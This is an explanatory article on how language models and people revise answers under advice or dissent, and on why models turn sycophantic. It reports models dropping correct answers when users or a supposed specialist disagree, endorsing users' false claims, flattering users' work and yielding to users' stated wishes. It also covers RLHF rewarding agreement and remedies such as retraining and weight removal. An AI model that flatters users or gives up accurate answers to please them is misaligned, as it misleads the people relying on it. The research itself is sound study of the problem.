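The left side is the judge's selectivity, or how many times more likely the judge is to change a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the odds that a first answer was right, which is 9 for a judge with 90% accuracy. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same condition and notes that these odds rise steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. A judge with 95% accuracy who changes more than one in 19 right answers will lose accuracy even after correcting every mistake.

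Revising is therefore riskier for accurate judges, who have more right answers to lose. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open-weight models revise their answers without any advice. On school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its right ones wrong. On yes/no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected the same share but made only 5% of its right answers wrong. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 17% to 43%, while the larger one's fell by 1.1 points because 89% of its first answers had been right.

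Final accuracy alone doesn't show how selective a judge was. Reitich gives the example of GPT-4, which went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. It may have corrected none of its nine mistakes and made eight right answers wrong, or corrected all nine and made 17 right answers wrong.

### Models facing an advisor who always disagrees

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, measured these rates on 1,989 yes/no questions about medical abstracts (890), scientific claims (299) and contracts (800). Each question came with an excerpt meant to settle the answer. Each model answered once, and the researchers then continued from that answer in three separate ways. They asked the model only to reconsider, told it that another assistant had given the opposite answer, or told it that an assistant specialised in the field had given the opposite answer.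 The other assistant gave no reasons, so the model had no new evidence about the question itself.

All five models in the main test lost between 1.9 and 16.1 points of accuracy when the supposed specialist disagreed. The four newer models in the last four rows of the table answered 250 questions with somewhat different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Model | First answers right | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed | Selectivity | Selectivity needed | Change in accuracy |
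| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% | 1.7 | 6.7 | −11.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 23.3% | 26.1% | 1.1 | 5.8 | −16.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 10.2% | 22.6% | 2.2 | 8.7 | −6.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 15.5% | 62.0% | 4.0 | 4.9 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 11.4% | 65.6% | 5.8 | 7.1 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 12.6% | 22.2% | 1.8 | 8.3 | −8.8 |
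| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 7.1% | 16.0% | 2.3 | 9.0 | −4.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 | 8.8 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 1.4% | 14.8% | 11.0 | 8.3 | +0.4 |

Every model changed wrong answers more readily than right ones, but only Claude Opus 4.8 did so by enough to pass the threshold. This is weak evidence that it revises well, because it changed only seven answers, four for the better and three for the worse, so its gain of 0.4 points amounts to one question. It also changed the same shares of right and wrong answers when nobody disagreed with it, which suggests that it avoided a loss mainly by ignoring the specialist.

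The word "specialised" did not always cause the losses. The rates in the other conditions imply that Claude Sonnet 4 lost about 4 points when simply asked to reconsider and about 16 when an anonymous assistant disagreed, so the label added nothing. GPT-4o-mini lost about 6 points to anonymous dissent and 11 to the specialist. Llama-3.1-8B gained about 1.4 points from anonymous dissent, because its selectivity was then 5.7, above the 4.9 it needed. The label made it change more right and wrong answers, but the increase was proportionally larger for right answers, so the gain became a loss.

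Dissent can lower accuracy more when it comes with an argument. In a separate test, the specialist argued for the opposite answer in two sentences. GPT-4o-mini corrected 70% of its first mistakes but also gave up 28% of its right answers. Because 92% of its first answers had been right, its accuracy fell by almost 20 points. The four newer models didn't change their answers significantly more often when the specialist added an argument.

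### Making revision more selective

Tang and Lin also told three of the models to check whether the excerpt supported a change and to revise only if it did. The models then changed 76 right answers to wrong ones, down from 171, and corrected 45 wrong answers, up from 39. Most of the net loss disappeared, but the models would still have done better by keeping all their first answers. Part of the improvement could have come from the filler text in the prompts, which differed between the two conditions.

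The instruction helped less when the specialist gave an argument. With the instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 20.2% of its right answers to wrong ones, compared with 24.7% without it. For GPT-4o-mini, the rate was 24.6% compared with 28.1%, though this difference could be chance. Five other models showed no clear change. A plausible argument can make the excerpt seem to support the wrong answer, so it may still mislead a model that follows the instruction.

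Telling a model how reliable the dissenter is also affects how often it changes its answer. Adding "but they may be wrong" to the specialist's description cut the share of answers changed from 7.8% to 1.4% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 13.6% to 9.2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. A developer whose system has an automatic critic could therefore tell the model that the critic objects to everything.

Another option is to choose in advance which answers the model should reconsider. Zhang trained classifiers to pick them from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on reading questions, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about causes, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results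 exploratory, but they show why a developer should compare any such filter with both always revising and never revising.

### When the advisor can also agree

The dissenting assistant in Tang and Lin's test was a very bad advisor because it always gave the opposite of the model's answer, so it was right only when the model had been wrong. If the model is right 90% of the time, such an advisor is right 10% of the time.

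An ordinary advisor sometimes agrees with the judge, and agreement gives the judge no reason to change. Berger and colleagues use this to write an equation for a person with an AI advisor. Let p be the person's accuracy and q the AI's. Let r be the rate at which the person accepts right advice after first giving the wrong answer, and w the rate at which they accept wrong advice after first giving the right one. If the two make independent errors,

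final accuracy = p × q + p × (1 − q) × (1 − w) + (1 − p) × q × r

The three terms cover cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects the advice, and where the person rightly accepts it. Subtracting p gives

change in accuracy = (1 − p) × q × r − p × (1 − q) × w

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. In 100 cases, the AI correctly disagrees with the person in 24 and wrongly disagrees in 14. If the person tossed a coin in each disagreement to decide whether to accept the advice, they would correct 12 answers and spoil 7, ending at 75%. Always accepting the advice would bring them to 80%, and perfectly telling right advice from wrong would bring them to 94%. Accepting advice indiscriminately helps here because the AI is right in most of the disagreements.

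For yes/no questions, this conclusion doesn't require independent errors. The number of questions only the AI gets right, minus the number only the person gets right, always equals the difference between their total right answers. If the AI is more accurate overall, a person who accepts its advice at random will therefore gain accuracy on average. Shared mistakes reduce the number of useful disagreements but can't turn this gain into a loss.

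### What a test with bad advice can show

Accepting advice at the same rates can lower accuracy in one test and raise it in another. In Tang and Lin's test, GPT-4o-mini changed 28.2% of its wrong answers and 16.9% of its right ones, which lowered its accuracy by 11 points. If it accepted advice at those rates from an independent advisor with 90% accuracy, it would gain about 1.8 points, because the advisor would be right in 57% of their disagreements, compared with 13% in the test.

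The test results give an estimate of how accurate an advisor each model would need. Under the same assumptions, the advisor's accuracy must exceed the share of the model's changes that turned a right answer into a wrong one, because both figures depend on the ratio of a × h to (1 − a) × b. That share was 80% for GPT-4o-mini, 84% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 55% for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. By this estimate, all four could gain from an advisor somewhat less accurate than themselves.

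These estimates assume that the model would accept advice from the better advisor at the same rates. This is reasonable if the prompt looks the same, since one exchange doesn't show that the advisor disagrees with everything. The assumption that their errors are independent is stronger, because questions that are hard for the model are often hard for its advisor too.

A loss of accuracy in a test like this therefore doesn't show that the same deference would hurt with a good advisor. It does predict what would happen where disagreement is automatic, such as in a system with a critic that opposes every answer or a user who challenges every reply. The comparisons between anonymous and specialist dissent are also informative, because the advice was equally bad in both. Whether changing an answer raised accuracy is a separate question from whether the change was reasonable given what the model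 knew at the time.

Reitich's experiment shows how much the advisor matters when the advice is real. Two models each solved the same 500 arithmetic problems, then solved them again after seeing the other's worked solutions.

| Model giving the final answer | Accuracy alone | Advisor's accuracy alone | Accuracy with advice | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
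| Llama 3.2 | 83.8% | 34.6% | 67.4% | 32 | 114 |
| Mistral | 34.6% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 263 | 10 |

Mistral's accuracy rose sharply when the stronger Llama advised it, while Llama's fell 16 points when Mistral advised it. Testing only Mistral with Llama's advice would suggest that models take advice very well, and testing only the reverse would suggest that they trust each other too much. When Mistral gave the final answer, the pair scored 1.4 points higher than Llama alone, which hardly justifies running a second model.

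### How well people tell right advice from wrong

People in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed had some ability to tell right advice from wrong. When advice contradicted their first answer, they accepted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found much higher acceptance among 46 physicians answering multiple-choice questions about skin disease. Each physician answered alone, saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether the sources supported it, and could then revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. Their selectivity was about 12, well above the 2.4 needed for accuracy to rise.

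Much of this selectivity came from the quality of the advice. The AI was right in 171 cases where the physician had been wrong, and wrong in only 48 where the physician had been right. The physicians accepted 64.3% of the right advice and 35.4% of the wrong advice, so they were only 1.8 times as likely to accept advice when it was right. With an advisor who always disagreed, the same acceptance rates would have lowered their accuracy by about 6 points instead of raising it by 12.

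Physicians accepted both right and wrong advice more often when they judged that at least one source supported the AI's answer. Acceptance of right advice was 76.9% with apparent support and 34.0% without it. For wrong advice, it was 65.2% and 8.0%. Some extra trust was justified, because the AI was right in 84% of these disagreements when a source seemed to support it and in 67% when none did. But physicians who saw apparent support accepted wrong advice almost as readily as right advice. The sources may not have caused all of the increase in acceptance, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its sources more generously.

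A change that makes people follow an AI more often can raise accuracy without improving their judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. People followed 67.8% of the right advice with one interface and 77.4% with another, but the wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% with the first to 35.4% with the second. They still responded appropriately on more trials overall with the second interface, about 67% compared with 62%, because most of the advice was right. The same change in behaviour would have made the results worse if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time.

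An AI can also spread error by agreeing with a person who is wrong. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced players agreed on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. The teams missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right suggestion, but this rose to 64.5% when one of the AIs had confirmed their wrong answer. The players had reason to take the agreement seriously, but it often kept them from adopting the other AI's correct answer.

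On open questions like these, teams can also reach the right answer when neither they nor the AIs gave it at first, an outcome the yes/no equation leaves out. Teams did so in 5.5% of such cases. Wrong suggestions can contain a useful clue, so counting only how often people accept advice may understate its value.

### Independent judgements instead of advice

People who struggle to tell right advice from wrong may do better if they never have to. The procedure that Berger and colleagues tested avoids the problem by having a second person settle any disagreement between independent human and AI judgements. When all errors are independent and both people have accuracy p,

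accuracy = p × q + p × (1 − q) × p + (1 − p) × q × p

This is the accuracy of a majority vote among two people and an AI. The table compares the vote with AI advice, using the average acceptance rates of 34% and 20% from the ten datasets. The last two rows use the accuracies of people and AI in judging whether hotel reviews were fake and whether book reviews were positive.

| Person alone | AI alone | Advice, average acceptance | Advice, always accepted | Independent judgements |
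| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 80% | 75.4% | 80% | 82.6% |
| 51% | 87% | 64.2% | 87% | 69.5% |
| 88% | 84% | 88.6% | 84% | 95.2% |

When both parties are accurate, as in the last row, it is hard to do as well by taking advice as by using the independent procedure. A person who accepted 20% of the wrong advice would have to accept 99% of the right advice to match it. When people are barely better than chance, the second person settles disagreements poorly, and following a strong AI works much better.

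The real results broadly followed this pattern, though the formula overstates the benefit because people and AI share some mistakes. The independent procedure outperformed plain AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The 0.2-point difference, for beer reviews, was too small to matter. For book reviews, the advantage was 2.2 points, about a third of that implied by the table.

Taking advice was clearly more accurate than the independent procedure only for the hotel reviews, and only when the AI gave people more than its answer. People who also learned how accurate the AI was beat the independent procedure by 6 points, and those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its answer beat it by 4. Both groups had good reason to follow the AI, since they were nearly guessing on their own. Across 16 comparisons with an AI that provided explanations or other such information, the independent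 procedure was better in 11, about equal in 2 and worse in 3. Those 3 were all for hotel reviews.

Which procedure is better also depends on how often the AI is right when it and the person disagree. The second person confirmed the AI's corrections about twice as often as people receiving advice accepted them, but rejected its wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people receiving advice. At those rates, the independent procedure is better if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements, and in the ten datasets it was right in about 62%. Advice would be better with a worse AI, or where following the AI into an error does much more harm than missing one of its corrections.

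Whether advice or the independent procedure works better can depend on who the second person is. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, Berger and colleagues divided them into thirds by their accuracy without advice. When the second person came from the highest third, a person from the lowest third gained 17 points more from the independent procedure than from advice. When the second person came from the lowest third, everyone did 1 to 3 points better with advice. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors make the first judgements and keep its most accurate doctors for disagreements.

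### The cost of a second person and the problem of shared errors

The independent procedure needed a second person in about 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. That is much more human work than AI advice requires, but less than having two people judge every case. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated the effect of replacing one of two human readers with AI, with a further human review to settle disagreements. Cancer detection rose by 17.7% or 20.2%, depending on which cases a screening site sent for review, and total reading time fell by 32.1%. But the number of reviews rose by 60.3%, and the new procedure missed 40 cancers that the two human readers had found. This comparison shows that AI can replace one independent reader, but not whether it would help more as an advisor.

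When a person and an AI judge independently, neither can persuade the other of a mistake, but both can still make the same one. The procedure then accepts their shared wrong answer without further review. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, makes the same point about errors that the AI shares with human readers, and recommends judging a screening AI partly by how well it complements those readers.

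Shared errors can remove the whole advantage of the procedure. Suppose the AI with 80% accuracy is right in only half of the 30 cases out of 100 that the person with 70% accuracy gets wrong. Both are then right in 65 cases, only the AI is right in 15, only the person is right in 5, and both are wrong in 15. A second person with 70% accuracy would settle 14 of the 20 disagreements correctly, for a total of 79, while the AI alone would get 80 right without either person's work.

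Independent answers can also be combined without a second person, by giving more weight to the more confident party. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this with 171 neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models. Each had to pick which of two versions of an abstract reported a study's real results. The researchers fitted a regression to earlier answers to determine how much weight to give each party's confidence. Adding a person improved every team of models, even though people were less accurate than the models on average.

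This method needs a record of past answers, parties that make different mistakes, and confidence that rises with accuracy. Yáñez and colleagues calculated the models' confidence from the probabilities the models gave to the two texts. The AIs in the trivia tournament reported their own confidence instead. When they disagreed with the players, using that reported confidence to choose between the answers worked little better than chance.

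## Whether models agree with users because of evidence or because of the user

There are two main explanations for why a model abandons its answer when a user disputes it. The approval explanation is that training on people's preferences rewards agreement, so models learn to say what the user seems to want. The updating explanation is that models treat any claim in the prompt as evidence, whoever makes it, and give it too much weight. Both predict that models will repeat users' mistakes, but they differ on what should happen when the same claim comes from someone else, and on what a developer might lose by training the behaviour away.

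### How training can reward agreement

Companies train assistants partly on comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the companies then train the assistant to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people prefer responses that agree with them, an assistant can learn to agree even when the user is wrong.

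Sharma, Tong and colleagues provided much of the early evidence that models agree because of the user in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). The five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, gave more positive feedback on a poem or argument when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

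"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from a human preference dataset that Anthropic had published. GPT-4 labelled how the responses in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which response people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

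Training can turn a small preference into a large change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the process, in which the probability of each response after training is proportional to

probability before training × e^(β × reward)

Here β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose a model endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and endorsements earn one more point of reward than corrections. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of endorsement by about 2.7, so the rate rises to 40%. With β at 2, it rises to 65%. But if the initial rate were 0.1%, training with β at 1 would raise it to only 0.3%, so a model that already gets the facts right almost every time has some protection.

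The reward depends on both how often and how strongly people prefer agreement. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs, 60% of people choose the agreeing response over the correction, but in the tenth, 99% choose the correction. People choose the agreeing response in most comparisons, but the average log-odds slightly favour correction, and so would the average reward.

To test whether reward models favour agreement or correction, the researchers had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt in a set where the user had made a mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for about 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then generated several new responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from a larger number of responses made sycophancy more common on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less common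 on the rest. Optimising for human preferences can therefore reduce sycophancy on prompts where correcting responses score higher.

They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a response endorses a false claim. In the example above, a penalty of one point would cancel the advantage of agreeing and keep the rate at 20%. The developer would need to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' claims were false.

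Newer evidence suggests that people prefer agreement less strongly and less consistently than the simplest version of this explanation assumes. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how far each response in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In the Anthropic data, people preferred the response that agreed more 35.5% of the time and the one that agreed less 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on responses, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collected preferences in five countries.

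The gap was often largest where the user's claim was valid and agreement was appropriate. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment, where people slightly preferred less agreement. The gap therefore depends on whose preferences a company collects and how.

These results are consistent with the approval explanation. If most users' claims in the data are valid, people may reward agreement for good reasons, and the model may still learn that agreement in general is rewarded. AI systems that grade responses during training could add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with grading instructions that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than a model trained with instructions that played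 down those values. They chose these values because they seemed likely to have this effect; values chosen at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

### Treating a claim as evidence

The October 2026 study led by Itai Shapira, who also co-wrote the analysis of RLHF, argues for the updating explanation. It starts from the fact that an assistant has to revise its answers when the prompt contains new information, such as a user's message that a meeting has moved to Thursday or a newer population figure from a search. The assistant can't check most of these claims, but most are probably true, so a general tendency to accept claims in the prompt is useful. That tendency leads to sycophancy when the claim is a user's unsupported opinion. On this view, the model would make the same mistake if the opinion came from somebody else.

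Shapira and colleagues judge whether a revision is excessive by the support available when the model made it, regardless of whether the new answer proved correct. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answer to a yes/no question, and a textbook that is right 95% of the time gives the other answer. The model should switch. Even if the textbook's answer turns out to be a misprint, deferring to it was sound. Similarly, a model that abandons a well-supported answer because of a user's wild guess has over-agreed, even if the guess was right.

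The model doesn't have the correct answers, so judging it by the outcome would hold it responsible for information it couldn't have used. This matters especially when researchers present only false claims, because every revision towards a claim is then an error and a model that ignores everyone gets a perfect score.

Outcomes over many questions are still informative, much more so than a single outcome. If a model repeatedly fails the break-even condition with advisors typical of ordinary use, it is probably weighing advice badly.

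### Testing a model against its own probabilities

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure excessive revision on questions with no agreed answer. They ask a model for several probabilities and test whether these are consistent with Bayes' rule.

Suppose a model is asked whether a negotiation will end in a deal. Its prior, the probability it gives before seeing new evidence, is 40%. The new evidence is that the seller has cut the price. The model estimates the likelihood of a price cut as 60% if a deal is coming and 20% if not. Together with the prior, these likelihoods imply a 67% chance of a deal. If the model instead gives 75% when asked directly for its posterior, the probability after the price cut, it has updated more than its own estimates imply it should.

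The researchers ask for the posterior in three versions of the prompt. The first contains no opinion, the second adds that a named person believes there will be a deal, and the third replaces that person with "I". The difference between the first two shows the effect of hearing an opinion, and the difference between the last two shows the extra effect of that opinion being the user's. The researchers use moral judgements, questions about what is socially acceptable in different countries, and conversations with unknown outcomes. The table shows the average shifts in log-odds.

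| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Extra shift for the user's opinion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

Starting from 50%, a shift of 0.07 leads to about 52% and a shift of 1.16 to about 76%. All six models shifted more when the opinion was the user's, but the extra effect was small in Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Most of GPT-4o-mini's shift occurred whoever held the opinion, as the updating explanation predicts. The two Llama models shifted almost entirely because the opinion was the user's, which fits the approval explanation better. But the extra shift doesn't have to come from a tendency to please, because it could be reasonable to expect a user to know more about the situation than a stranger called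 Emma.

The models were inconsistent even when they were given no one's opinion. Their stated posteriors typically differed by 20 to 45 percentage points from the posteriors implied by their other answers. Adding the user's opinion generally increased the error when a model had already updated too much on the evidence. The opinion reduced the error when the model had updated too little, because it pushed the model in the right direction, so sycophancy can make a model look more rational.

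The standard is also flawed because Atwell and colleagues calculate the correct posterior from the original evidence alone, which treats the user's opinion as no evidence at all. An independent user who is right 60% of the time on yes/no questions would justify a shift of about 0.41, slightly more than GPT-4o-mini's total shift of 0.40 and well above Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.15. Comparing the user with a third party therefore separates the two explanations better than measuring error against Bayes' rule.

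### Training models to be consistent

Atwell and colleagues tried three remedies. The first corrects a model's probabilities after it gives them. If past outcomes show that a prior of 40% should have been 50%, the odds of both the prior and the posterior are multiplied by 1.5, so a posterior of 75% would become 82%. Correcting both reduced the inconsistency, but correcting only the prior made it worse.

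The other two remedies retrain the model. BayesSFT trains it on 600 of its own most consistent posteriors, so that it gives the same probability whether the prompt includes no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's. BayesDPO shows it pairs of possible posteriors and rewards the one closer to the value given by Bayes' rule. In tests on Llama 3.2 1B, both reduced the model's inconsistency.

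With BayesSFT, the extra shift for the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for a third party's opinion rose from about zero to 0.66. The model mostly stopped favoring the user but started following other people too. BayesDPO reduced the user's extra shift less, to 0.41, and raised the shift for a third party's opinion to 0.29. A developer who measured only the user's extra shift would have preferred BayesSFT, although the user's total influence fell further with BayesDPO.

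It is also unclear how much a stated probability reveals. Atwell and colleagues call these figures "behavioral commitments" and don't assume that they match anything inside the model. A model that moves from 70% to 95% after hearing only an opinion has changed its advice, whatever the cause. But the figures depend on how researchers ask for them. With no opinion in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini's typical inconsistency was 20 percentage points when they asked for a probability and 42 when they asked how many times out of ten it would predict the outcome. A model could also learn to state consistent numbers while its ordinary advice remained sycophantic.

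### The same false claim from different sources

The experiments by Shapira and colleagues use multiple-choice questions, so they don't depend on stated probabilities. The GPT-5.6 and Claude models gave more weight to sources that seemed more reliable, and they followed false claims from professors and textbooks more often than the same claims from the user. A model that responded only to the user's wishes would not be expected to do either.

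Most models also followed a lookup tool's answer nearly as often when the user reported it as when the tool returned it. The support a user offered therefore mattered a great deal, even though the claim came from the user.

In another test, the user and an outside source backed different wrong answers in the same prompt. The researchers also swapped the answers between them so that neither had the more plausible one overall. When models abandoned their original answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. Any tendency to favour the user's opinion was therefore weaker than the effect of better support.

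The researchers then tested whether it mattered who would see the answer. They told the models either that the user would see it and could respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases, they said that the score depended only on being correct. The user's false suggestion had about the same effect either way. To check that the models hadn't ignored these instructions, the researchers added a choice between a fixed number of points and a larger number that the model would earn only if the user received the response. When points depended on who would see the response, the models took that into account in their choices.

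### Resisting users and accepting corrections

If the updating explanation is right, making a model less sycophantic could also make it less willing to accept good corrections. To test this, Shapira and colleagues used their equal mix of true and false suggestions and compared how often models accepted them from users and from credible sources.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a credible source's answer |
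| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 followed users much less often than Sonnet 5, but that alone doesn't show better judgment, because it also rejected most suggestions from experts, textbooks and tools, including correct ones. Sonnet 5 followed users far too readily when their opinions carried little evidence, but it distinguished more between users and these other sources. The rates at which it followed the two differed by 20 points, compared with 6 for Opus 5.

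This difference between models could reflect how confident each was in its first answers, since a confident model resists answers from any source. The researchers therefore also changed the behavior of individual models, for example by telling them to avoid being overly agreeable. These changes made the models adopt fewer answers from users, but also fewer from credible sources. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the frontier models and 0.90 in two smaller open-weight models.

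This trade-off is harmful if the model overreacts only to the user, but not if it overreacts to everyone. Suppose a user's guess should shift the model's log-odds by 0.4 and an expert's answer should shift them by 2.2. If the model makes both shifts twice as large as they should be, halving its response to every claim corrects both. But if it responds correctly to the expert and shifts by 2 for the user, correcting its response to the user this way means dividing every response by five. The expert's answer would then shift the log-odds by only 0.44, about as much as the user's guess should.

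### Removing the weights behind sycophancy

To test whether sycophancy and useful updating share a mechanism, Shapira and colleagues removed some of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They collected 512 examples of each model giving way to a user's unsupported claim and estimated how much setting each weight to zero would reduce the probability of these responses. They protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary answers and set 1,000 of the billions of others to zero.

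Llama then gave in to users on 37.5% of new questions, down from 57.4%, and Qwen did so on 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Setting 1,000 randomly chosen similar weights to zero had almost no effect. Performance on most other tasks changed little.

The models also became less responsive to reliable outside sources, even though none of the examples used to choose the weights involved one. The table shows the average shift in log-odds towards a claim before and after the removal.

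| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User gives a wrong answer | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Reliable source gives a wrong answer | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Reliable source gives the right answer | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |

In Llama, the removal weakened correct answers from reliable sources by 53% and wrong answers from users by only 35%. The tradeoff was much better in Qwen, where the removal weakened correct answers from reliable sources by 25% and wrong answers from users by 42%.

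Some of the lost updating may have been overreaction. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time and whose errors are spread evenly over the other three justifies a shift of about 3.3. Llama's shift towards a reliable source's correct answer fell from well above this to slightly below it. The comparison is rough, because models' unadjusted probabilities are often too extreme, but it suggests that responding less to good sources isn't always worse.

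The researchers also chose a new set of weights using only claims from reliable sources. This set shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with different examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped by about 1%. The two behaviours therefore share part of their mechanism, but much of it is specific to one or the other.

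### What the approval explanation can reply

The approval explanation is about how a model came to agree too much, while most of these experiments test what triggers the agreement now. Both explanations could be true. Training that rewards agreement with users might strengthen a general tendency to accept claims, including those from textbooks and tools.

This also weakens the experiment with the hidden audience. Training a model on responses that people would read does little to teach it to behave differently when nobody will read them, so it could keep agreeing because training made agreement automatic. The instruction that only correctness counted may also have reduced any tendency to seek approval in both conditions.

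Some results are hard to explain unless models give users special weight. Shapira and colleagues found that models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Atwell and colleagues had found the same pattern with probabilities. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. A profile seldom provides much evidence about whether a claim is true. However, an earlier conversation with a different persona also increased agreement, so the models weren't only adapting to the person asking.

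The best evidence for the approval explanation may be that models change correct answers when users wish for a wrong one. Shapira and colleagues tested statements such as "I'd be pleased if you said" followed by a wrong answer. A wish isn't evidence about a fact, yet these statements changed 58% of Llama's correct answers and 74% of Qwen's. For Qwen, ordinary expressions of belief or doubt changed 51%. Part of the effect could come from the wrong answer appearing in the prompt, or from the model treating the wish as an instruction.

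It may also be easier to reduce a model's deference to users' wishes than to their stated reasons. An instruction to consider whether the user's claims were correct cut Llama's rate of giving way to wishes from 58% to 4%, but its rate of giving way to stated reasons fell only from 90% to 79%. Qwen's rate fell from 74% to 42% for wishes and from 72% to 70% for reasons. This hints that developers could reduce deference to wishes without making a model ignore reasons. But the instruction also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 57% to 36%, so it would be a poor remedy as worded.

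The updating explanation also covers only factual claims. Removing the weights didn't consistently reduce excessive praise for users' work or validation of their moral views. A user who says "I wrote this poem" gives the model almost no evidence that the poem is good, so the approval explanation seems to fit flattery better.

### A graded measure of agreement

A model can become slightly more sympathetic to a false claim without endorsing it, and counting changed answers misses this shift. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measures such shifts in ordinary replies, using 349 statements on subjects such as health, history and politics. Each statement had about 32 prompts expressing varying degrees of belief or doubt, and the researchers screened out prompts that gave new evidence.

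Two language models read each prompt and estimated how likely its author seemed to think the statement was. They also estimated the probability expressed in the tested model's reply, as the price that someone who sincerely wrote it would pay for a bet worth $1 if the statement were true. The Pander Score is the slope of the tested model's expressed log-odds against the user's, multiplied by 100. A model that would express 50% to a neutral user would express about 65% to a user who seemed 90% sure if its score were 28, and about 82% if its score were 70.

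The table gives the scores of six flagship models in August 2026. In conversational prompts, the user mostly wants an answer to a question. In instructional prompts, the user assigns a task that assumes the statement is true, such as writing a report. The researchers kept only prompts where the truth of the statement clearly mattered.

| Model | Conversational | Instructional |
| --- | --- | --- |
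| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

All 18 models in the full test scored higher on instructions. In one example, a user asked for signs with an exaggerated health figure. Grok 4.6 repeated the figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the signs with a corrected one. Asking for a sign provides no more evidence for a claim than asking whether the claim is true, so overweighting evidence is unlikely to explain the whole increase. Models may have learned to please the user, or to complete a task without questioning its premise.

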